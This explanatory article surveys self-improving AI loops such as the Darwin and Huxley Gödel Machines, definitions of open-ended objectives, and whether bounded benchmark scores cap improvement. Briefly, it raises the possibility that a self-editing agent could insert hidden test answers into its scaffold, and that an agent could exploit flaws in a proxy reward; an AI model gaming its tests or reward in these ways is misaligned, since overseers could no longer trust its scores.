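# Open-ended objectives for self-improving AI systems and how they are evaluated

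## How a self-improvement loop works and what its objective does

A self-improving AI system helps produce better versions of itself. It may rewrite the software around its language model, train on data it generated or set itself new tasks, and it keeps the changes that raise some score. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that would begin once machines could design more capable machines. It stayed mostly theoretical until language models could write working code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74% dated from 2026, though its search favoured recent work. In the survey's definition, "better" always means better according to some evaluator, the mechanism that produces a quality signal for each candidate.

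Many such signals have a maximum score. A system that solves every task in a test cannot score higher, even if it keeps improving. Some researchers therefore look for open-ended objectives, where the task is never finished and real improvement can keep showing up in the results.

### The parts of the loop

In a self-improvement loop, a proposer suggests a change to the system, an evaluator scores the changed version, and a selection rule determines which versions the loop builds on next. The loop usually also has an archive of earlier versions, so that the search can go back to one of them. A plant breeder runs a similar loop with crosses, yield measurements, a choice of what to sow and a seed bank. Unlike an improved wheat variety, however, an improved coding agent can make the next change itself.

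Self-improvement loops differ in what they change. The mildest change only the model's outputs. The model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, and the gain disappears when the episode ends. Other loops rewrite the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. These edits last, people can read them, and they need no retraining. Loops that make deeper changes update the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. In these loops the system generates its own training data or rewards, and its progress depends on how good those are. The most extensive loops do AI research, proposing hypotheses about AI methods and running the experiments.

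These categories overlap. AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), edits a research agent's scaffold and scores each version on AI research tasks. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator change as well.

### One round of a coding agent that edits itself

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a loop that edits a scaffold. It starts from a single coding agent, which is a language model with fixed weights and two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests that check whether a repair works. The agent does not see these tests while it attempts a task.

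1. The selection rule draws a parent from the archive. In the first round the archive holds only the starting agent.
2. The system picks at random a task that the parent failed. (Some rounds start instead from a goal that the designers wrote, such as avoiding empty repairs.) A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log, its attempted repair and the results of the hidden tests, and writes up one general improvement in the form of a feature request.
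3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to a total of 200.
5. A child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The system discards the rest.

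The resulting edits resemble those a human engineer might make. In the lineage of the best agent, one edit let the file viewer show a chosen range of lines, and another had the agent replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. A third made the agent try again, up to three times, when its repair was empty or changed only test files. Because o1 reads the hidden tests, an edit could in principle insert answers into the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

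### The vocabulary of evaluation

The *objective* of a loop is the quantity it uses to select changes, here the share of coding tasks solved. The designers wanted an agent that programs better and therefore rewrites itself better. That is harder to measure, so the share of tasks solved serves as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. The *evaluator* is whatever produces the score, here the hidden tests. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, such as the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. It gives a *bounded score*, one with a fixed maximum, since no agent can solve more than all 500 problems.

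The *baseline* is the score against which a gain is measured, such as the 20% of SWE-bench tasks that the starting agent solved. A *held-out test* uses tasks that play no part in the search. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from the SWE-bench run on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. It solved 28.9% of them, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

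Scores can improve much more on tasks used in the search than on other tasks. When the search optimized for Polyglot itself, the score on the 50 tasks it used rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller.

### From proof to experiment

The "Gödel machine" in the name is a much older design. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can replace any part of its own code, including the part that searches for replacements, but only after it has proved that the replacement is useful. Useful has an exact meaning here. The designers supply a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from the present step to the end of the machine's life:

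u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ]

where r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the last step. The initial code also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. A proof searcher then generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and a proof, until it finds a proof that making this rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of searching on and finding something better later. A rewrite that passes therefore beats waiting, and from this Schmidhuber derives that each accepted change is globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

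The demand for proof also makes the design hard to use. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine has to skip some real improvements. With limited time, it has to skip many more. Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that no practical implementation existed yet.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a tool that runs tests. It would probably help a coding agent, but that depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Nobody can derive the answer from axioms, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries changes out on a benchmark, using variation and selection in place of proof. This changed the objective as well as the standard of evidence, from a utility with no set maximum in Schmidhuber's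 formula to a percentage of tasks solved, which cannot exceed 100.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

The published SWE-bench run lasted 80 rounds over about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on subsets of SWE-bench Verified. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the improvement was from 14.2% to 30.7%. Both results date from 2025 and were obtained with models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet that are now far behind the frontier.

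The selection rule gives every agent in the archive a weight and draws parents in proportion to it:

weight = σ(10 × (score − 0.5)) / (1 + number of working children)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the search is more likely to pick the weaker but unexplored agent. Zhang and colleagues compared the system that uses this rule with three altered versions.

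| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, which shows why an archive might matter.

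It is less clear whether the agents were learning from their failures. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined 145 edits from the public logs, each prompted by one failed task. Twelve edits repaired the task that prompted them, compared with an expected 16.4 if the choice of failure had made no difference. In the main SWE-bench run, the average edit changed the score by only 1.1 points, and a typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks while breaking about six others.

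The same study then simulated the run under the original rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive, using edits whose true effects averaged zero but varied as much as the real ones. The best simulated agent reached a median score of 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. The simulation used the spread of effects from the runs it was meant to explain, so it shows that selection could have been enough to produce the improvement, but not whether anything else contributed. The result still suggests that the objective matters a great deal, because if edits don't improve agents on average, the score used to select among them determines the direction of change.

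Self-editing had one visible benefit. In the full system, 51.3% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit.

### Rating an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the explicit assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at improving itself, because self-improvement is a coding task. This assumption looks weak outside coding, since getting better at writing poems would not necessarily make an agent better at editing its own software. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) responded by making the procedure that proposes changes editable too. Their system's score rose from 0.0 to 0.710 on held-out tasks in which it predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. Part of that gain was easy to achieve, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the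 wrong format. The researchers do not claim to have shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

Even within coding the assumption is shaky. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that a high scorer can have poor descendants while a mediocre agent founds a strong line. Their system takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word clade for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The quantity they want is an agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP: the expected performance of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the system estimates it by pooling every test result in the subtree so far, the agent's own included:

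CMP = successes / (successes + failures)

Take two invented agents, each with two children, and let every agent attempt 20 tasks.

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 27 of 60 = 0.45 |
| Agent B | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 36 of 60 = 0.60 |

Agent A is the better coder, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would choose it as a parent nearly twice as often as Agent B. But A's children got worse, while B's got better. Pooling the results across each lineage therefore ranks B above A. It also bases each rating on 60 results instead of 20, which helps when every test costs money.

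The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to expand. For each agent, it draws a random number from a probability distribution based on the pooled successes and failures, then expands the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it is occasionally chosen. Always choosing the agent with the highest pooled rate would lock the search onto an early leader. As the budget runs down, the distributions narrow and the search increasingly favors the agents with the highest pooled rates.

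The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each child as soon as it exists, while the Huxley version decides separately when to create agents and when to test them. It creates a new agent only when the total number of test results, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents in the archive, so a hundred results allow about 16 agents. When it tests, it favours agents with good records of their own. The strongest members of a clade therefore count for more in the pooled rate, which brings it closer to the performance of the best descendant, which CMP is meant to capture.

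Wang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but the real system has only an estimate of it. The proof makes the generous assumptions that only the final agent counts, tests are repeatable, proofs use no budget and each self-modification uses one unit.

To check that estimate, they used finished searches to measure how well each guide had predicted the best score among an agent's descendants, leaving out the results most directly tied to the answer. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, with each prediction weighted by the number of tests behind it, the correlation was 0.78 for pooled success and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure. Without the weighting, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.41. On Polyglot, pooled success was clearly the better predictor with or without weighting.

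From the same 40% start and with 800 test results each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks out of 60. The saving in computation is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved a stronger starting agent from 53.2% to 61.4%.

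Both machines still use the share of tasks solved as their objective, and that share has much less room to rise now than it had in 2025. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised a small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by editing only the scaffold. That leaves under seven points of headroom, the distance between a score and its maximum. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped recommending it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives contamination as one reason, meaning that benchmark material has leaked into models' training data.

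In the Darwin Gödel Machine, only agents that score below 100% can become parents. On Polyglot, every edit also starts from a failed task, so a perfect agent would leave the diagnosing model with no failure to diagnose. Because the score that drives selection has a maximum, the loop could no longer improve an agent that reached it, even though that agent would be the best in the archive.

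## What makes an objective open-ended

The Darwin Gödel Machine's score would stop guiding the search at 100%, so an obvious remedy is an objective with no ceiling. People use that phrase for four different properties:

- The scale has no maximum. Whatever the score is, a higher number exists.
- Nobody knows the best attainable value. A limit may exist, but no one can say where it lies.
- The target moves. What the system has to beat changes as the system improves.
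- New achievements keep appearing. The system goes on producing things that differ in some important way from everything before them.

An objective can have one of these properties and lack the others.

| | No maximum on the scale | Best value unknown | Target moves | New achievements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for printing longer strings | Yes | No | No | Only longer strings |
| Speed record | Depends on the unit | Yes | The record rises, the measure stays | Yes, but gains may shrink towards zero |
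| Chess opponent | No, the win rate stops at 100% | Yes, for perfect play | Only if the opponent learns | While both sides improve |
| Biological evolution | No fixed scale | Yes | Yes, as other species evolve | Yes, so far |

A program that earns a point for every character it prints can always increase its score. Its best score on a given machine depends only on the machine's speed and memory and the time allowed, and the program never has to learn anything to reach it.

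A runner's time in a 100-metre race cannot fall below zero seconds, but the same run measured in metres per second has no mathematical maximum. Changing the unit removes the limit on the scale without changing how fast the runner can run. A runner can also keep setting records forever while improving by only a limited amount in total. If a runner improves from 10 to 11 metres per second, then by 0.5, then by 0.25, and each later gain is half the one before, every run sets a record but the speed never reaches 12.

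A chess program that wins every game against a fixed opponent cannot raise its win rate any further, even though nobody has worked out perfect play. If the opponent also learns, as in self-play, the win rate can still distinguish better play from worse, although it cannot exceed 100%.

Evolution is the usual model of a process without an end, and biologists often assume that it needs a changing environment. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested this on *E. coli* bacteria that had evolved for 60,000 generations in flasks with the same limited supply of sugar. Earlier work had fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, with t as the number of generations and fitness as the growth rate relative to the ancestor's:

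hyperbola: fitness = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4431)

power law: fitness = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.095

The hyperbola levels off at 1.70, while the power law's growth slows but has no limit. The hyperbola predicted a gain of 1.3% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9%. More than 1,100 new competitions showed an average gain of 5.1% across the nine populations tested.

The bacteria kept improving although the experimenters held the environment constant. However, researchers cannot determine from a finite record whether fitness will increase without limit or approach a distant limit. The power law also predicts slow progress: after a million generations, which would take more than four centuries at the laboratory's pace, fitness would be only about 2.25 times the ancestor's.

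### Definitions from artificial life

The first attempts to define open-endedness came largely from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in simulations. Its researchers wanted simulated evolution that keeps producing new forms, but most of their simulations settled into a fixed state or a repeating cycle. They still disagree about what counts as open-ended. According to *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2026), some accept continual novelty as enough, while others also require complexity to grow without a preset bound.

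Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, took continual novelty as their working definition and proposed four conditions that any such system must meet:

1. An individual has to pass some nontrivial test, the minimal criterion, before it can reproduce.
2. New individuals create new ways of passing that test. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
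3. Individuals decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. Their potential size and complexity have no bound in principle.

Soros and Stanley's list of conditions for open-ended evolution leaves out ranking by fitness because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others, and a ranking may discard the ones that would. Their minimal criterion is pass or fail, which is about as bounded as a score can be, but in their account evolution stays open-ended because the number of ways to pass it grows.

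Soros and Stanley tested the second condition in a simulated world called Chromaria. Each creature has to find a place whose colours match its own, and only those that succeed reproduce. Successful creatures stay where they settled, so their bodies become new coloured places for others. In the control runs, the creatures could not sense one another, which removed those new places. Each version ran five times in each of two worlds, for 50,000 reproductions per run. The population spread to new locations and colours in every standard run and in none of the controls. The variance of the creatures' paths was 1,273 in the standard runs and 380 in the controls in one world, and 1,579 and 625 in the other. The experiment supports one of the four conditions, over a limited period.

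*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) reduced open-endedness to a single property. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time t, the process will still generate something at a later time t′ that this observer finds new. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct items, because another new one always follows.

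That is a weak requirement, as Sigaud and colleagues point out. An agent whose goals are to count to ever larger numbers passes if the observer is easily impressed. So does one that aims for higher and higher speeds that converge on its top speed. They suggest more demanding observers, or goals drawn from new kinds of goal space, and acknowledge that their definition does not imply any progress in performance.

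Banzhaf and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction, which *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* summarises. Variation produces new instances of a known type, such as ever higher numbers. Innovation adds a new type, and transformation adds a new kind of type. Only a system that keeps producing innovations and transformations counts as open-ended.

Infinity also causes a practical problem, because nobody can watch a process forever. Sigaud and colleagues propose plotting the number of new goals over time and extrapolating. If the curve flattens towards a constant, the agent is not open-ended, but even logarithmic growth would qualify. As with the bacteria, it can take a lot of data to distinguish a slowly growing curve from one that is flattening.

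### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) gives the definition that much recent machine-learning work uses. In this definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, game strategies or research papers. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

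The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the observer's prediction of artifact T is when the observer has seen only the first t artifacts. E denotes the average over random outcomes.

Novelty means that the future always holds something harder to predict. However much the observer has seen, and whichever future artifact it considers, a less predictable one comes later:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

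Learnability means that experience helps. For any given artifact, an observer that has seen more of the earlier ones makes a better prediction:

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A very simple process meets both conditions. Suppose that a setting in a program moves up or down by one at random in every round. The best forecast of its future value is its present value, and the expected squared error equals the number of rounds ahead:

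E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

After round 3, the expected error rises from 7 for round 10 to 17 for round 20, so the setting is novel. After round 8, the expected error for round 10 has fallen to 2, so the setting is also learnable.

Together, the two conditions rule out pure noise, a problem in earlier research on curiosity. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a virtual maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Agents that received only this reward never found it. Agents that were also rewarded for failing to predict what they would see next typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically because changing the channel kept producing prediction errors, which earned the agents more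 reward.

Hughes and colleagues consider two such televisions. One shows uniform random noise. At first, the observer learns how the noise is distributed. Once its model matches that distribution, all future frames are equally unpredictable. No later frame is harder to predict than an earlier one, so the television no longer meets the novelty condition. By the same reasoning, they argue, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended to an observer who can model that dataset.

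In the other case, a remote control occasionally switches the television to an arbitrary new distribution. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels carry no information about the next one. A longer history does not improve the observer's predictions, so the learnability condition is not met.

A training reward can make a similar distinction. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, subtract the error that the agent's model could never remove from the error it makes now:

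reward = current error − estimated error after full training

The reward is the model's current prediction error minus its final error, which a second network, the critic, learns to estimate. For random static, the two errors become equal and the reward goes to zero. An unexplored corridor has a high current error and a low final error, so the agent is rewarded for going there. In a small simulated grid with both learnable and random events, this reward produced a more accurate model faster than rewarding raw prediction error did.

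### The observer and the time horizon

Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both novel and learnable. A mouse could not learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would find nothing new in them.

In Go, for example, a program's strategies would never be novel to an oracle that knew perfect play and tracked how often the program beat it. An average human player would soon find them novel, but would at some point stop learning because the play had become too strange to follow. Once an observer can no longer learn from a system, the system is no longer open-ended to that observer, even if it keeps improving.

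The loss function also determines what counts as interesting. A research student who follows another laboratory's papers will probably study the methods and ignore the font, but an observer whose loss measured fonts would judge the same papers differently. Hughes and colleagues therefore require the loss to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's artifacts and judge a sequence it invented itself.

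*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition but notes that relying on an observer introduces subjectivity. Hughes and colleagues address this by arguing that whether a system is open-ended can be measured once the observer is specified. For example, one could test how well people predict the system's next artifacts, or use a language model as the judge. *ROTATE* (2025), which trains agents to work with unfamiliar partners, applies the definition's two inequalities to its training process.

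Real observers can only watch a system for a limited time, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness over a time horizon. They call a system finitely open-ended with horizon τ if both conditions, novelty and learnability, hold up to time τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold on every timescale. For AdA, an agent trained on automatically chosen tasks, they estimate the horizon at about a month of training, after which novelty levels off.

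An observer's memory can also limit how long a system stays open-ended. Someone who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles will keep finding surprises, and the earlier articles will help them understand the later ones. But eventually the reader starts to forget. A person who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. At that point a longer reading history no longer helps, so learnability fails even though the encyclopedia hasn't changed.

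Strict learnability is hard to satisfy in practice, because a single unhelpful artifact violates it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which the loss may rise with experience, as long as the probability of a rise stays below some small δ.

Even the strict version does not guarantee that a system explores its whole domain. Self-play had produced a long series of novel, learnable strategies in AlphaZero-style Go programs, but other researchers still found strategies that beat strong programs of this kind and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

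### Measuring the information behind a reward

The two inequalities also don't require a system to get better at anything. The program with the randomly drifting setting satisfies both, though nothing drives it to improve. Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting irreducible randomness from the loss in practice, which might exclude this case. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object more broadly that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable policies without acquiring any information that improves its performance.

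Their alternative starts from performance. They work with bandits, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. The average reward of each action depends on facts about the environment, θ, that the agent does not know at the start. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to earn ρ on average:

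B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the environment and the agent's action, which measures how much the action depends on the environment. It is zero if the agent would act the same way in every environment.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of eight boxes, all equally likely. An agent that picks blindly earns 1/8 on average, so the bit-equivalent of 1/8 is zero. To earn 1 every time, the agent has to pick the right box out of eight, which takes three bits of information. No higher reward is possible, so the bit-equivalent never exceeds three bits.

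Zhu and Van Roy average the bit-equivalent of the agent's expected reward over the first T rounds. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. Such an agent keeps finding useful information at a steady rate and turning it into reward.

The word "useful" matters because an agent can learn a lot that serves no purpose. If a slot machine always pays the same amount, a number between 0 and 1 with infinitely many digits, one pull reveals all of them. But the agent needs at most three bits of information to choose the best of eight such machines.

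The string-printing reward is not open-ended. Its score rises as long as the program runs, but the program needs no information about its environment to print another character, so every score has a bit-equivalent of zero.

### Why endless slot machines are not enough

A harder case is an endless row of slot machines whose average payouts are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These payouts have no upper bound, so an agent that keeps trying machines will keep finding better ones. The best of a thousand machines pays about 3.2 on average, and the best of a million pays about 4.9.

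Zhu and Van Roy prove that this environment is not open-ended. The machines are interchangeable before play begins, so we can number them in the order the agent first tries them. After T rounds, the agent has tried at most T machines, and it can do no better than use the best of these. Identifying that machine takes at most log₂ T bits of information, which is about 10 bits after a thousand rounds and 20 after a million. The average bit-equivalent therefore grows no faster than log T, which is much slower than linear growth.

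The set-up is limited in two ways. The agent can't use what it learns about one machine to predict the others, and it can play only one machine at a time. Once it has found the best machine, what it learned about the other 999,999 helps it earn reward only by showing that they are worse.

### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example lets the agent choose more than one option at a time. The options are an endless row of switches. In each round, the agent turns on any finite number of them, and its reward is the sum of those switches' values plus noise. The values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, written N(−1, 1).

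Most switches are harmful. A value above zero lies more than one standard deviation above the mean, which happens with probability 0.159, so about 16% of switches are worth turning on. If the agent knows a switch's value, it turns the switch on when the value is positive and leaves it off otherwise. The average gain per known switch is

E[max(value, 0)] = φ(1) − Φ(−1) = 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to the left of a point. An agent that knows 100 switches will on average turn on 16 of them, each worth about 0.53, for a total of 8.3. With 1,000 known switches it can expect 83.

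Each good switch keeps producing reward while the agent looks for others, so the rewards from old and new discoveries add up. Earning the higher reward also requires more information. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, so a reward of 8.3 requires at least 24 bits. A list of which of the 100 switches to turn on contains about 63 bits, which is enough.

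An environment can be open-ended even if some agents can't exploit it. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses to choose agents to expand, samples a plausible value for each switch and turns on the switches whose sampled values are positive. With infinitely many untested switches, it would turn on infinitely many. If the designer restricts the method to the first M switches, it still turns on 16% of the untested ones, each of which lowers the reward by 1 on average, so the expected reward falls without limit as M grows.

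A small, fixed M avoids those losses but imposes a ceiling, because M on-or-off choices can never use more than M bits. Zhu and Van Roy remove the ceiling by letting M grow. They divide time into periods that double in length (1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on), and in each period the agent considers a number of switches equal to a small fixed fraction of the period's length. Total reward then grows with the square of time and the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time, which they prove is the fastest possible rate.

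### A bounded reward that passes

Rewards in the switch environment have no upper limit, but an environment can be open-ended even when its rewards are bounded. Zhu and Van Roy also consider a version that passes the sum x of the switch values through an S-shaped function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. They prove that this version is also open-ended when the rewards have no noise.

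The reason is that the last stretch towards 1 gets more and more expensive in information. The bit-equivalent satisfies

B(ρ) ≥ 2 log₂(1 / (1 − ρ)) − 2 bits

Reaching an expected reward of 0.9 takes at least 4.6 bits of information, 0.99 takes 11.3 and 0.999 takes 17.9, so each additional nine in the reward raises the minimum by about 6.6 bits. An agent that tests one new switch per round and keeps the good ones can keep adding nines. Zhu and Van Roy prove an upper bound on the gap between its expected reward and 1 that shrinks tenfold about every 40 rounds. The information needed therefore grows steadily while the reward barely increases.

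| Environment | Reward has a maximum | Information behind the reward | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing longer strings | No | None | No |
| Eight boxes | Yes | At most 3 bits | No |
| Endless slot machines | No | At most log T | No |
| Endless switches | No | In proportion to T | Yes |
| Endless switches, reward between 0 and 1 | Yes | In proportion to T | Yes |

An objective is therefore open-ended in this sense if there is always more to find out and the reward depends on finding it. The score doesn't have to be unbounded, and an unbounded score isn't enough by itself. When the score is bounded, a practical test may still be too coarse to measure small improvements near the maximum. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, for example, the gap between 99.9% and 99.99% is less than half a task.

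### What the definitions leave to the designer

All of these definitions leave an important choice open. Soros and Stanley's conditions require a minimal criterion, which stops the search if too strict and produces nothing of interest if too lax. Sigaud and colleagues let the observer decide what is new. Hughes and colleagues' inequalities cannot be evaluated until someone chooses an observer, a loss function and a time horizon.

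Zhu and Van Roy's definition does not require an observer, but it takes the reward as given. If that reward is a poor proxy for what the designer wants, an agent could use more and more information to exploit the reward's flaws and still meet the definition. The designer must also supply a schedule for widening the agent's search.

Zhu and Van Roy's results cover only bandits, where an action doesn't change the environment. In a self-improvement loop, each accepted change alters the agent that makes the next one, and they leave environments that change in this way to future work. The contrast between slot machines and switches is still a useful guide. A loop that generates unrelated agents and keeps the best resembles the row of slot machines, where further progress becomes rare even on an unlimited scale, while a loop in which useful edits add up is closer to the row of switches.

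## Whether a fixed ceiling stops self-improvement

The case against bounded scores is a short argument:

1. A self-improvement loop builds on changes that raise its score.
2. The score has a maximum.
3. The total gain therefore cannot exceed the distance between the starting score and the maximum.
4. If the loop runs forever, its gains must shrink towards zero.
5. Near the maximum, better and worse versions get almost the same score, so selection has little left to work with.

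Steps 3 and 4 follow from the first two by arithmetic, while step 5 also depends on how finely the test can measure. Even if all five steps hold, the system may reach another limit first, or someone may replace the test before it stops being useful.

### The bound on the total gain

Let V0 be the starting score on a scale from 0 to 1, and let g1, g2 and so on be the gains in the best score so far. After T rounds the best score is

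V0 + g1 + g2 + … + gT ≤ 1

and therefore

g1 + g2 + … + gT ≤ 1 − V0

This holds for every T, so even over infinitely many rounds, at most (1 − V0) / c of them can gain a fixed positive amount c or more. Any more would push the total past the ceiling. A system that starts at 0.70 has 0.30 left to gain, so at most 30 rounds can add 0.01 or more, and at most 300 can add 0.001 or more.

Those 30 rounds don't have to come first or in a row. A loop could make no progress for a thousand rounds and then gain 0.20. If its gains keep halving, it may also level off well below the maximum.

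### A fixed or a growing set of edits

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) prove that if a system starts at score V0 and can reach nothing that scores above some ceiling B, its gains add up to at most B − V0 and shrink to zero. They also prove that if every round gains at least some fixed c > 0, the score after T rounds is at least V0 + cT, which eventually passes any ceiling.

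On one account, the ceiling depends on the set of edits that an agent can reach. Repeated self-revision levels off unless that set keeps growing, and it can level off even then, because a growing set can still bring smaller and smaller gains.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues hypothesize that the set can grow while the model's weights stay frozen. Suppose an unreliable test hides whether a repair works. The agent writes a small script that runs the relevant code in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. It can now check repairs that it could not check before. The researchers also assume that a frozen model has an ultimate ceiling, which is the best quality that any scaffold it could build would allow. Neither assumption has been tested.

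A new tool can extend what the system can do, but it does not raise the maximum score. If the scale ends at 1, the score cannot keep rising by c in every round. The second case therefore needs a measure of quality without a maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that a genuinely open-ended objective would contradict their assumption that quality has a fixed maximum.

### Evidence from repeated revision

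To study gains in practice, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave a coding agent four rounds to repair each of 55 real problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. They used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, and a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. They also varied what the agent saw in later rounds, which was either nothing from its previous attempt, its previous repair alone, or that repair and the tests it still failed. They ran each combination of problem, model and feedback five times, for 1,650 runs in all, and scored repairs by the share of a problem's tests that passed.

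| Average gain in best score so far | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The gains shrink, as they eventually must under a fixed ceiling, but the experiment's design could explain part of the decline. Solved problems still count in the average gain but add nothing to it, and the remaining problems are harder. The loop also stopped working on each problem after its first success, so the effect of further rounds on those problems is unknown.

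The experiment also shows how an evaluator can lower a ceiling by accident. The researchers wrote their own scorer and first tested it on known correct repairs for 50 problems. It marked 23 of the repairs as failures, so an agent that found all 50 would have scored only 54%. The researchers fixed the two errors that affected several projects and replaced the problems the scorer still could not handle.

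Their second dataset, from their own company, contains 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming. A session is a run of commits (saved sets of changes) less than four hours apart. About half the sessions had only one commit. In 70% of the rest, the number of lines changed tended to fall from one commit to the next. In a fitted model, each commit was 0.77 times as large as the one before.

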